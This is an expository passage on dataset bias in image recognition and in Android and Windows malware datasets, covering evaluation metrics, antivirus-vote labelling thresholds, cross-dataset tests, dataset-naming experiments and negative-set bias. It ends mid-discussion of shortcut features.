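# Dataset bias in computer vision and how malware datasets differ

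## What dataset bias is and how image and malware datasets are made

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it is meant to represent. Machine learning researchers train programs on a collection of examples and usually test them on other examples from the same collection. If the collection is biased, a program can score well on it and badly everywhere else, and the score will not show the problem. Researchers in computer vision, which means getting programs to recognise what is in an image, have worried about this since the 2000s. People who build malware detectors worry about it too, but they disagree about how far the experience with images applies to malware.

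### Classifiers and how to score them

Most of these programs are binary classifiers, which sort items such as photographs or apps into two classes. The positive class holds whatever the designer wants to find, such as photographs with a car in them or malicious apps. The negative class holds everything else, which means every photograph without a car for a car classifier, and benign software, or goodware, for a malware detector.

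A classifier learns its sorting rule from examples instead of following one written by hand. The designer collects items with known labels and splits them into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until it gets most of the training set right, and the designer then runs it on the test set, which was not used in training. The test score predicts performance in use only if the test items resemble the items the classifier will later sort. In the standard theory, the training items, the test items and the items in use all come independently from the same distribution.

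This assumption routinely fails for malware, because malware authors keep producing new kinds of malicious code. Such a change in the incoming data is called concept drift. In *TESSERACT*, a critique of how researchers evaluate Android malware detectors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much concept drift lowers the scores of several detectors.

The scores themselves are simple arithmetic. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware, about the share that Pendlebury and colleagues assume for Android. A classifier goes through them with this result:

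| | Flagged as malware | Passed as goodware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Goodware | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

It sorted 93.5% of the apps correctly, which sounds better than it is, since a program that passed every single app would get 90%. So researchers use other measures:

- Precision is the fraction of flagged items that deserve the flag: 80 / (80 + 45) = 0.64.
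- Recall is the fraction of the positive class that the classifier finds: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of the negative class that it flags by mistake: 45 / 900 = 0.05.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. The harmonic mean sits close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier can't buy a good F1 with recall alone.

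F1 depends on the mix of items as well as on the classifier. Removing 800 of the 900 goodware apps at random should leave about 5 false positives. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision rises to 80 / 85 = 0.94 and F1 to 0.86, even though the classifier has not changed. Pendlebury and colleagues ran this experiment on two real detectors and found the same pattern.

Computer vision researchers often report average precision instead. Many classifiers give each item a score and let the designer choose how high a score counts as a "yes". To calculate average precision, researchers sort the items from highest score to lowest, measure the precision of the list down to each true positive, and average those values. If five photographs include two with cars, and the classifier ranks the cars first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking gives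 1.

For data that change over time, Pendlebury and colleagues added the area under time, or AUT. They compute a score such as F1 separately for each successive test period, usually a month, and take the area under the resulting curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With N periods and a score f(k) in period k,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2.

A detector whose F1 goes 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 over three months has an AUT of 0.6.

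### Collecting images

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, a 2011 paper by Torralba and Efros that compared popular image datasets, describes how researchers largely made early image datasets in response to the faults of previous ones. COIL-100 consisted of a hundred household objects against a black background. Collections of professional photographs, such as Corel's stock pictures, added more complicated scenes. The makers of Caltech-101 searched Google for 101 kinds of object and cleaned the results by hand, partly because professional photographs had come to look too polished. Other researchers, unhappy with pictures of one object in the centre of the frame, assembled their own sets of busier scenes. Then came the very large collections from the internet, including ImageNet, whose makers queried several search engines in several countries.

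Labelling images is comparatively easy. A person looks at the picture and records that it contains a car, and for some tasks draws a box around the car. Anderson and Roth (2018), who introduced the EMBER malware dataset, point out that images take relatively little time to label and often need no expert. That makes crowd-sourcing possible. Torralba and Efros suggest starting with a large set of unlabelled images and having a crowd label them, because a keyword search returns only certain kinds of picture.

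Negative examples take almost no extra work to obtain. In a collection with labels for many objects, the pictures without a car serve as the negative class for "car". The collectors' choices of what to photograph or search for therefore also determine what "not a car" looks like.

### Collecting software

A malware dataset usually needs a source of goodware, a source of malware, and a way to tell them apart without having a specialist manually analyze every file.

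For Android, the main source is AndroZoo, a collection at the University of Luxembourg that held 27,429,858 app files in June 2026 and is still growing. *AndroZoo++* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes how the apps are collected. For most sources, the team wrote a crawler, a program that browses an app store automatically. The crawler downloads each app it doesn't already have from that store, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and archives it. Google Play limits how much one account or internet address can download, so the team spread the job over as many as seven machines in three countries. Other apps come from Chinese stores such as Anzhi, which screened its apps less strictly than Google did, and from F-Droid, a repository of open-source apps.

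Each record in the catalogue lists the store that carried the app and the number of antivirus products that flagged it. The dates are less dependable. For example, *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) reproduces the record of a Google Play app with no antivirus detections and a creation date of 1 January 1981, a placeholder that appears throughout the catalogue.

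AndroZoo is large, but its maintainers state in a retrospective, *AndroZoo*, that they cannot say what fraction of Google Play's apps it holds because they cannot list them all (Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues, 2024).

Malware also comes from dedicated repositories such as VirusShare, an invitation-only library of live samples that its operators find with web crawlers. Some researchers combine the two kinds of source, which can cause problems. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examines APIGraph, a widely used Android dataset whose goodware comes from Google Play and whose malware comes mostly from VirusShare.

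Copyright makes datasets of Windows programs hard to share. Researchers share malware freely, but they often have no right to pass on commercial software. EMBER, which Anderson and Roth released in 2018, avoids this problem by publishing measurements of 1.1 million Windows files, most of them labeled, instead of the files themselves.

### Labels by antivirus vote

Deciding whether a program is malicious can take even a trained analyst a long time, so researchers rely on antivirus products. They send the file to VirusTotal, a service that runs it through more than 70 scanners and lists each result but gives no final verdict. VirusTotal's *How it works* notes that scanners sometimes flag harmless files. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the example of a file with a result of "34/72", meaning that 34 of the 72 scanners flagged it as malicious. The researcher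 then has to decide how to label the file.

Datasets usually label a file as malware if the number of antivirus scanners that flag it reaches a threshold. Pendlebury and colleagues count an app as goodware if no scanner flags it and as malware if four or more do. *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools* (2025) sets the malware threshold at ten. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the successor to EMBER, has 3.2 million files in six formats and requires detections from five scanners whose makers have no known ties to each other.

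| Source | Files | Goodware | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Android | no detections | 4 or more |
| *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools* | Android | no detections | 10 or more |
| Anderson and Roth | Windows | no detections | more than 40 |
| Joyce and colleagues | six formats | no detections on a later rescan | 5 or more unrelated scanners |

*Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020), a study of these labelling rules, lists others. One dataset labelled a file as malware if a single scanner detected it, another required detection by half of all scanners, and Drebin required detection by two of ten scanners chosen for their reputation. A file with twelve detections would be malware under most of these rules but neither malware nor benign under the 2018 EMBER rule.

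Researchers normally leave out grayware, the apps that fall between the two thresholds. Pendlebury and colleagues put these at about 13% of AndroZoo and drop them, arguing that either label would be unfair to classifiers designed with a different threshold. The loss is much larger as a share of flagged apps. Chow and colleagues calculate that a threshold of four discards over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that any scanner has flagged. Antivirus companies disagree most on these apps, so leaving them out probably tilts a dataset towards easy cases. Anderson and Roth acknowledge this and call EMBER relatively easy.

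Chow and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters by rebuilding two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, with different thresholds. On APIGraph, one strong classifier had an AUT of 0.84 at the original threshold of 15, 0.83 at four and 0.77 at two. On Transcendent, the threshold made no statistically significant difference. Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of two, the lowest value that earlier work had found stable, while *MH-1M* recommends four.

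Scanner results for the same file also change over time. Salem and colleagues found an app that another team had released as goodware because a 2013 scan had no detections. When they had it scanned again in 2018, 17 scanners flagged it, and six months later fewer did. Pendlebury and colleagues end their data at the end of 2016, partly because of earlier evidence that detections settle after about a year. Joyce and colleagues rescan suspected goodware at least 30 days after it first reaches VirusTotal. They also set aside 6,315 files that no scanner detected at first but that later qualified as malware, to test separately how well classifiers handle evasive malware.

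Old collections don't get these corrections. VirusShare (2020) explains that its downloadable archives are snapshots that stay unchanged even if a sample later turns out to be harmless.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Torralba and Efros say an image dataset should be "a representation of the world" and is biased to the extent that it represents the world badly. They admit that this definition only makes sense for a particular observer and task, since a bird sees a different world from a person, so they take the world to be the surroundings people typically encounter and the objects common in them. They also admit that nobody can measure the bias directly, because comparing a dataset with the real visual world would require capturing that world in another dataset, which could be biased too.

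Pendlebury and colleagues instead use "bias" to mean any detail of an experiment's set-up that departs from the conditions of real deployment and can make the results misleading. They distinguish this from the bias in the "bias/variance trade-off" of machine learning textbooks, which concerns the errors of a learning method.

An experiment can be biased even when its data are representative. If a researcher randomly splits a perfectly representative sample of all Android apps from 2014 to 2016, the classifier trains on some apps from 2016 and is tested on some from 2014, whereas a deployed detector can't train on apps from the future. The two kinds of bias overlap when, for example, a test set is half malware, which both misrepresents what is on people's phones and inflates the F1 score.

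Pendlebury and colleagues set malware research apart from computer vision, and part of the difference may come from the word "bias" itself. But they also give two substantive reasons. They argue that malware researchers have fewer benchmarks, meaning shared datasets with a fixed test procedure for comparing methods, and that goodware is less likely to grow without limit than the class of everything that is not a car. Are these differences real? If so, do they make malware a different kind of case, or just a milder or harsher version of the one Torralba and Efros described?

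## The computer vision view: compare datasets to find their bias

Nobody can compare a dataset with the visual world itself, so Torralba and Efros compare datasets with each other. The makers of the popular datasets all had roughly the same aim, to sample the objects and places that people ordinarily see. If they had all succeeded, it would be hard to guess which dataset a picture came from, and a car detector trained on one would work about as well on the others. Researchers can test both predictions. If either fails, at least one of the datasets is biased, though the test doesn't show which. If both hold, the datasets could still share a bias, for instance if photographers everywhere tend to frame cars the same way.

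### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros began testing the first prediction with a game. They printed three pictures from each of twelve datasets and asked people in their labs to match the pictures to the datasets. Most people got more than 75% right, but the pictures were the ones that were easiest for a classifier to place, not a random sample.

They then had a computer guess which dataset random images came from. They took 1,000 images from the training portion of each of the twelve datasets and turned each image into a list of numbers in one of four ways. The simplest was a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail, and the most elaborate counted how often certain patterns of edges occurred. A linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, learned to assign each image to a dataset. They tested it on 300 new images per dataset and repeated the experiment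 20 times. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% (1/12) for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

Some of the differences the classifier picked up are harmless, because scene collections and object collections differ on purpose. The classifier often confused Caltech-101 with its successor Caltech-256, and one scene collection with another. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from five datasets along boxes that labellers had drawn. The classifier named the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The most recognisable Caltech-101 cars were side views, and the most recognisable ImageNet cars were racing cars. PASCAL VOC, the benchmark for a yearly recognition contest, had cars at unusual angles. In LabelMe, a collection of busy scenes assembled by researchers, small objects often stood in front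 of the car.

A classifier that can tell which dataset an image came from might be using a trait that has no effect on recognising cars, so its success doesn't show that the difference between the datasets matters.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A cross-dataset test directly measures the damage from dataset bias by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another for the same task. Torralba and Efros complained in 2011 that almost nobody published such results, and they later kept a list of exceptions on their paper's web page.

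They chose six datasets that all had labelled cars and people. For classification, where the program decides whether a picture contains a car, they trained each classifier on 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, tested it on 50 with and 1,000 without, and averaged the results over 20 runs. For detection, where the program also has to find the car's position, they trained on 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples and tested on 10 positive and 20,000 negative. The table gives average precision for car classification, on a scale of 0 to 100. Ranking the test pictures at random would score about 5.

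| Trained on | SUN09 test | LabelMe test | PASCAL test | ImageNet test | Caltech-101 test | MSRC test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
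| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

The scores in a row depend on both how well the classifier generalizes and how hard each test set is, so a small drop doesn't show that a dataset is nearly unbiased. The classifier trained on PASCAL scored 35.2 on PASCAL's own test pictures and an average of 32.6 on the other five datasets, a drop of only 7%. Its score on Caltech-101 was 44.2, higher than on PASCAL, but the classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 there.

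Comparing scores within a column is fairer, because every classifier in a column is tested on the same pictures. In the SUN09 column, the classifier trained on SUN09 scored 28.2 and the other five scored between 7.5 and 14.7. SUN09 consists of whole scenes, which makes it hard for classifiers trained on pictures of single objects. In five of the six columns, the classifier trained on the column's own dataset scored highest. The exception is PASCAL, where the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0 and the PASCAL classifier scored 35.2.

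Averaged over the table, classifiers scored 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others, a drop of 48%. Hard or easy test sets can't explain the drop, since each test set counts equally in both averages. Without Caltech-101, which is far too easy, the averages are 44.6 and 24.7, still a drop of 45%, so that dataset isn't the cause either. Torralba and Efros remark that a loss of this size would make a PASCAL contest winner one of its worst entrants. Classification of people fell from 43.7 to 23.4, and car detection from 72.4 to 44.8.

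These numbers are outdated. The training sets were tiny, researchers designed the image features by hand, and Torralba and Efros already thought Caltech-101 should have been retired years earlier. But researchers still use their test.

### Selection, capture and label bias

Most of these datasets came from the internet, yet they differed a lot. Torralba and Efros name several causes but don't measure how much each one contributes.

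Selection bias comes from which pictures the collectors gather, since some prefer street scenes and others prefer nature. Torralba and Efros found that automatically gathered datasets did better than hand-picked ones, but they expect ImageNet's use of several search engines to reduce the bias only somewhat.

Capture bias comes from how people take photographs. They usually put the object in the middle of the frame, and in a 2011 image search for "mug", almost every handle pointed right. Collectors can correct some of this bias by adding mirror images, shifted copies and random crops, although mirroring also reverses any text in the picture.

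Label bias arises because people define categories loosely. One labeller writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", or "painting" where another writes "picture", so a correct answer in one dataset is a mistake in the other. Torralba and Efros add negative set bias, which arises, for example, when a dataset's pictures without cars don't represent everything that isn't a car.

*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) helps show how large the label problem is. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on each of four datasets, two general (COCO and Objects365) and two of driving scenes (Cityscapes and BDD100K), and tested each detector on all four. On a scale of 0 to 1, the detectors averaged about 0.32 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.12 on the others, counting only categories that the training and test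 datasets shared.

They then scored the detectors more leniently, using a language model to match each detector's labels to the closest labels in the test dataset. This raised the average on foreign datasets to only about 0.15. So at least for these four, differences in naming account for a small part of the loss, and most of it comes from what the pictures show and how they were taken.

### The market value of a training example

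If datasets differ, an example from one should be worth less to a program that will work on another. Torralba and Efros put a price on it. They trained car detectors on growing numbers of examples and plotted average precision against the number of examples. Write AP(i→j, n) for the average precision on dataset j's test pictures after training on n examples from dataset i. The value α of one example from i on benchmark j is the number that satisfies

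AP(j→j, n) = AP(i→j, n/α).

A model needs n/α foreign examples to match the score it gets from n home examples. If α is 0.5, it needs twice as many. On a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, dividing n by α shifts the whole curve sideways by a fixed distance, so α can be estimated by sliding one curve until it lies on top of the other.

On the PASCAL benchmark, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car as a training example. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 1,250 car examples, and Torralba and Efros estimate that a modest improvement, perhaps 10% in average precision, would take about ten times as many, or 12,500. Reaching that with LabelMe cars would take 12,500 / 0.26, or about 48,000, which they round to 50,000.

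A value as low as 0.26 doesn't require a huge gap in performance. The two found that a detector's error, 1 − AP, fell roughly along a straight line when they plotted it against the number of examples with both axes logarithmic. That means 1 − AP = c × n^(−β), where c sets the height of the line and β its steepness. If the home and foreign curves have the same β, putting this into the definition gives

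α = (c_home / c_foreign)^(1/β).

When extra data reduces error only slowly, β is small and 1/β is large, so a small difference in error becomes a large difference in value. For example, if ten times the data cuts the error by a fifth, β is about 0.1, and a home dataset whose error is 12% lower than the foreign dataset's gives α = 0.26.

As training data, a PASCAL car was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet car on ImageNet's benchmark, but an ImageNet car was worth only 0.40 of a PASCAL car on PASCAL's. No example from another dataset was worth as much as one from the benchmark's own dataset, and on the Caltech-101 benchmark examples from other datasets were worth nothing. Torralba and Efros see no theoretical reason why values must stay below 1 and attribute the low values to the datasets' strong biases. They conclude that such data would be "better than nothing, but not by much" for training a program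 for real use.

Adding examples from other datasets can also make a program worse. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started from 5,997 breast screening exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, of which only 149 were suspicious. To get more positive cases, they added confirmed ones from a Chinese collection and from a collection of digitised X-ray films. They always tested on the same Newfoundland exams. The chance that the program ranked a random suspicious exam above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644.

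The design of the mixture probably explains much of this. All the normal exams came from Newfoundland, while all the added exams were abnormal and came from elsewhere. During training, an outside source was therefore a good clue that an exam was abnormal, but this clue was useless in the test. Such a clue is called a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but has nothing to do with what defines them. When Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the source of an exam instead, it separated the three collections almost perfectly, even though they had processed all the images identically.

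### Are the algorithms to blame?

Torralba and Efros raise an objection to their own argument: the datasets may be fine, and the problem may be poor recognition programs that learn quirks of the training pictures a better learner would ignore. People grow up in one small part of the world, with many local biases, and still recognise a car abroad.

They reply that no sensible algorithm can make up for some gaps. If every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, a learner can't work out from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. This is a good answer for such an extreme case, but most datasets are not that narrow. A PASCAL classifier is trained on many sorts of car, so either the dataset or the algorithm could be to blame when it fails. They seem to know this, since they ask only that people not put all the blame on the algorithms yet.

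One way to find out is to build an algorithm that knows about the bias. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, a group that included both Torralba and Efros, assumed that every dataset is a distorted sample of one common visual world. Their program learns a set of weights w for that world, and for each dataset i a correction Δ_i, so that the classifier for dataset i uses the weights w + Δ_i. Training looks for the w and Δ_i that make this sum as small as possible:

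½‖w‖² + (λ/2) × Σ‖Δ_i‖² + C₁ × (errors of w on all images) + C₂ × (errors of w + Δ_i on dataset i's own images).

The first two terms keep the weights and corrections small. The third pushes the common weights to work on every dataset, and the fourth lets each dataset's own correction capture its peculiarities. If λ is very large, the corrections shrink to zero and the result is an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data. If λ is zero, nothing restrains the corrections.

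Khosla and colleagues used four datasets and five categories (birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people). Their car results confirmed that pooling data can hurt. Classifiers trained only on the dataset they were tested on had a mean average precision of 0.743, compared with 0.699 for an ordinary classifier trained on all four datasets together and 0.709 for the common weights w.

The more important test was on a dataset that the program had never seen, after training on the other three. The common weights beat the ordinary pooled classifier in 24 of 25 comparisons, but improved average precision by a mean of only 2.8%. In detection the gain was 0.7%. The corrections did capture real differences between the datasets, since they could be used for Name That Dataset without any training for that task. For cars and people in the four datasets, a dataset's own correction was the best at picking out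 its pictures in seven of eight cases. So the program had identified much of what was peculiar to each dataset, but removing it helped only a little with new data. This is evidence against putting most of the blame on the learning method, though all of these programs still used hand-designed features.

### The naming game with neural networks

After 2012, neural networks replaced hand-designed features, and datasets grew from thousands of images to hundreds of millions. This growth should have reduced the bias if it came from small, hand-picked samples. But if neural networks are better at finding patterns, they should also be better at finding the ones that distinguish one dataset from another.

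Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, reran Name That Dataset to see which effect was stronger. They mostly used three collections: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, with a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It named the right collection 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. With six collections, accuracy was 69.2%, against 16.7% by chance.

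These figures aren't directly comparable with the 39% from 2011, which came from twelve datasets and far fewer training images. But the later datasets were supposed to be much more diverse, and networks could still easily tell them apart. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters, compared with millions in a typical one, reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

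As a control, Liu and He also drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, so there was no difference to find. The network could memorise a small training set, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance level. This shows that networks don't always find a way to tell datasets apart.

They tried all 20 combinations of three collections out of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. It was between 62.8% and 72.1% in the other four, which are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION. Both of these collections draw on Common Crawl. Collections from a shared source are harder to tell apart, as one would expect if much of the bias comes from where the collectors looked.

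The network could be relying on what the pictures show, which would be selection bias in the 2011 sense, or on technical traces unrelated to the subject, such as the degree of file compression. Liu and He added noise, blurred the images and shrank them, and accuracy stayed well above chance. At 32 by 32 pixels it was still 68.4%. They concluded that technical traces were not the main cause.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, stripped the pictures down further. They trained a new network on each stripped version of the three collections, with these results:

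| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Pictures rebuilt from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects only | 73.2% |
| Map of which type of object is where | 69.8% |
| Long written caption, no picture | 66.1% |
| Short written caption, no picture | 63.8% |
| A single average colour | 48.5% |

Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The caption result is the most informative, because captions don't preserve an image's compression or resolution. Zeng and colleagues also traced the differences to how people built the datasets. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and social events because people post those on Flickr. DataComp has more single objects on plain backgrounds because its makers kept pictures that resembled ImageNet's.

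Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) continued the dispute in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noting that the three collections store their pictures at different sizes. A network needs all its inputs at one size, and shrinking a large picture leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. Blurring or adding noise afterwards may not remove them. They trained networks to name the collection a picture came from, then showed them 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Depending on the network, between 746 and 831 of the textures were labelled "DataComp". At 640 by 640, a size typical of CC, about half were labelled "CC".

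They also shrank every picture to half the usual input size and enlarged it again to blur the traces of the original size. Accuracy dropped from about 85% to about 70%. When they trained networks only on the difference between each picture and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again, accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. That last result is weaker than it looks, because shrinking mostly destroys fine detail along edges. The difference image therefore probably still shows the outlines of objects, and Zeng and colleagues reached 73.2% with outlines alone.

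To measure only differences in subject matter, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2 instead of training a network on dataset names. DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled pictures to place similar ones close together. They clustered its output into three groups, which matched the three collections only 47% of the time. They infer that the collections differ in content much less than the naming game suggests.

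The inference is too strong. A program that sorts pictures into three groups will split them by whatever varies most, such as indoor against outdoor. Suppose outdoor scenes make up 60% of one collection and 30% of another. That is a serious selection bias, yet both collections would be spread over the same groups, so the groups would match the collections poorly. The method also relies on DINOv2 to represent the differences that matter, as they acknowledge. Together with the captions, the evidence suggests that the collections differ substantially in content and that technical traces also account for a good part of the 85%.

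Those traces would still matter if programs used them to recognise objects. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks that turn pictures into numbers for other programs to use. From those numbers alone, a simple classifier could often work out how strongly a picture was compressed, and it could guess the make of the camera better than chance.

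Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, explained why networks pick this up. In a large web collection, photographs of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so focal length is a clue to the subject. This is a form of capture bias that people can't see.

They tested the explanation by giving each ImageNet category its own compression setting and varying how many of its pictures used it. The stronger the link between compression and category, the worse the network did on ordinary test pictures and the better it did on test pictures with the same artificial link. But weak links did no noticeable harm, and the natural link in ImageNet is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). In the web collection, the link between camera settings and topic was stronger, at 0.255. Networks trained on a version with a weaker link recognised objects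 best.

In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained a network to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. Its F1 score was about 99% even after they cropped the images to the lungs and covered the corners where machines print their marks, and 89% when it received only the outlines of the organs. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similarly near-perfect result on the same four collections, and links it to the loss of accuracy when a program trained on one hospital's images is used on another's.

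Liu and He also revived the cross-dataset test. Their web collections have no shared labels, so they trained networks to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, which needs no labels, and recorded each network's error on every collection. On all six, the network trained on that same collection had the lowest error. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, had the best average but never beat the network trained on the collection being tested. Moving between DataComp and LAION raised the error very little: on DataComp, the network trained on LAION had an error of 1.787, against 1.772 for DataComp's own network and 2.668 for the one trained on YFCC. DataComp and LAION, the two collections that are hardest to tell apart, are therefore also the closest to interchangeable, as Torralba and Efros would have predicted.

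Some researchers still hope that larger datasets will solve the problem. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) attributes dataset bias to collections too small for the complexity of natural images. It suggests that for some visual tasks there is a critical size beyond which programs work on almost all real-world pictures. Liu and He's results don't refute this, because a program can do slightly better on images from its own training dataset and still do well everywhere. Testing whether it does requires scores on particular tasks, which the naming game doesn't provide.

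## Open-ended negative classes in image recognition

A car classifier needs examples of things that aren't cars, and nobody can list them all. Lakes, buses, blank walls and pages of text all belong in the negative class, as does any part of a picture that doesn't contain a car. A 500 by 375 pixel photograph contains about 8.8 billion different rectangles, and if it shows an empty field, every one of them is a negative example.

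Cars vary, but people mostly agree on what counts as a car. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, quote an earlier remark by Zhou and Huang that "each negative example is negative in its own way".

Since the supply of negatives never runs out, the experimenter decides how many to use. In their 2011 tests, Torralba and Efros used 20 negatives for every positive in classification but 2,000 in detection. Neither ratio measures how common cars are. Detection has no true ratio, because the number of car-free windows depends on how finely the designer sets the program to search each picture. For malware, researchers can at least try to estimate what share of real apps is malicious.

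The choice still affects the score because precision depends on the mix of items, as it does for malware. A detector that finds 8 of 10 cars and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other windows has a precision of 0.80 with 20,000 negatives and 0.29 with 200,000. Average precision also falls as negatives are added. A random ranking would score about 0.1 out of 100 in the 2011 detection test, compared with about 5 in classification.

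### Pooling the negatives of six datasets

Torralba and Efros wanted to know whether a "not car" in PASCAL differs from a "not car" in MSRC. They couldn't collect the real negative class, so they approximated it by combining the negatives of their six datasets.

For each dataset, Torralba and Efros trained a detector and tested it on that dataset's own pictures, using as many examples as in the cross-dataset detection test. They then repeated the test with the same kind of positives but drew the negatives from all six datasets together. They kept the number of negatives the same so that a random ranking would score the same in both tests. Adding the other datasets' negatives to the original ones would have lowered scores even if the new negatives were no harder.

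The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Car, own negatives | Car, pooled negatives | Person, own negatives | Person, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

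The detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL lost between 15% and 22% of their scores. Torralba and Efros suggest that these detectors confused some of the unfamiliar negatives with cars or people. The two researchers attribute ImageNet's result to the variety of its negatives, and think Caltech-101 and MSRC held up because those datasets are too easy.

Variety explains why the ImageNet detector didn't get worse, but not why it got 8% better on cars. The pooled negatives must have been easier for it than ImageNet's own, perhaps because ImageNet has more things that resemble cars. The test therefore compares the difficulty of two sets of negatives, so a dataset with unusually hard negatives can look unbiased.

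The test may also understate the problem. If the six datasets contributed equally to the pool, a sixth of the negatives came from the detector's own dataset. The pool also lacks any kind of scene missing from all six datasets.

On average, car detection performance fell about 6 points, from 70.0 to 64.1, when only the test negatives changed. It fell about 28 points in the cross-dataset test, where the positives also changed. So as far as this experiment could detect, unfamiliar negatives accounted for less than half of the loss in 2011.

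### Neural network features

These detectors used hand-designed features, and better features might have removed the bias. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) checked this in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* using DeCAF, features from the inner layers of a neural network trained on ImageNet. They trained cow classifiers on four collections, using 30 positives and 1,000 negatives, and tested each one on 18 positives and 1,000 negatives from every collection.

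They then ran the reverse of the 2011 experiment. They kept the test cows from another collection but took the test negatives from the same collection as the training data. If scores rose, unfamiliar negatives had been partly responsible for the earlier low scores.

| Trained on | Own collection | Other collections, their own negatives | Other collections, familiar negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 46.6 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
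| SUN | 40.1 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| ETH80 | 90.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| MSRC | 97.7 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

The last two columns are averages over the three other collections. Familiar negatives closed almost half of the gap for MSRC and SUN. They made little difference for ETH80, a collection of pictures of toys, and the PASCAL classifier did slightly worse. Tommasi and colleagues conclude that negative bias persists whichever features a researcher uses.

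The results support that, but the gains may overstate it. In the second test, all the cows came from one collection and all the negatives from another. The classifier had learned to reject images that looked like the negatives in its training collection, so it could rank a cow from a different collection higher just because the image didn't resemble those negatives.

### Representative and sufficient negatives

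Pooling negatives tests whether a dataset's sample of "everything else" is representative. Torralba and Efros raise a harder problem, whether the sample is sufficient to make a classifier learn the object itself. For example, nearly all pictures of boats also show water, so a classifier can do well by recognising water unless the negatives include rivers, lakes and seas without boats.

A representative sample of negatives can still contain too few examples to discourage a shortcut. Suppose all 500 boat pictures in a training set show water, and so do 2% of the 2,000 pictures without boats, the same share as in the world. Only 40 training pictures would count against treating water as a sign of a boat. On a test set of 50 boats and 1,000 representative negatives, a classifier that detected only water would flag all 50 boats and 20 other pictures. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.71,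 which might look respectable.

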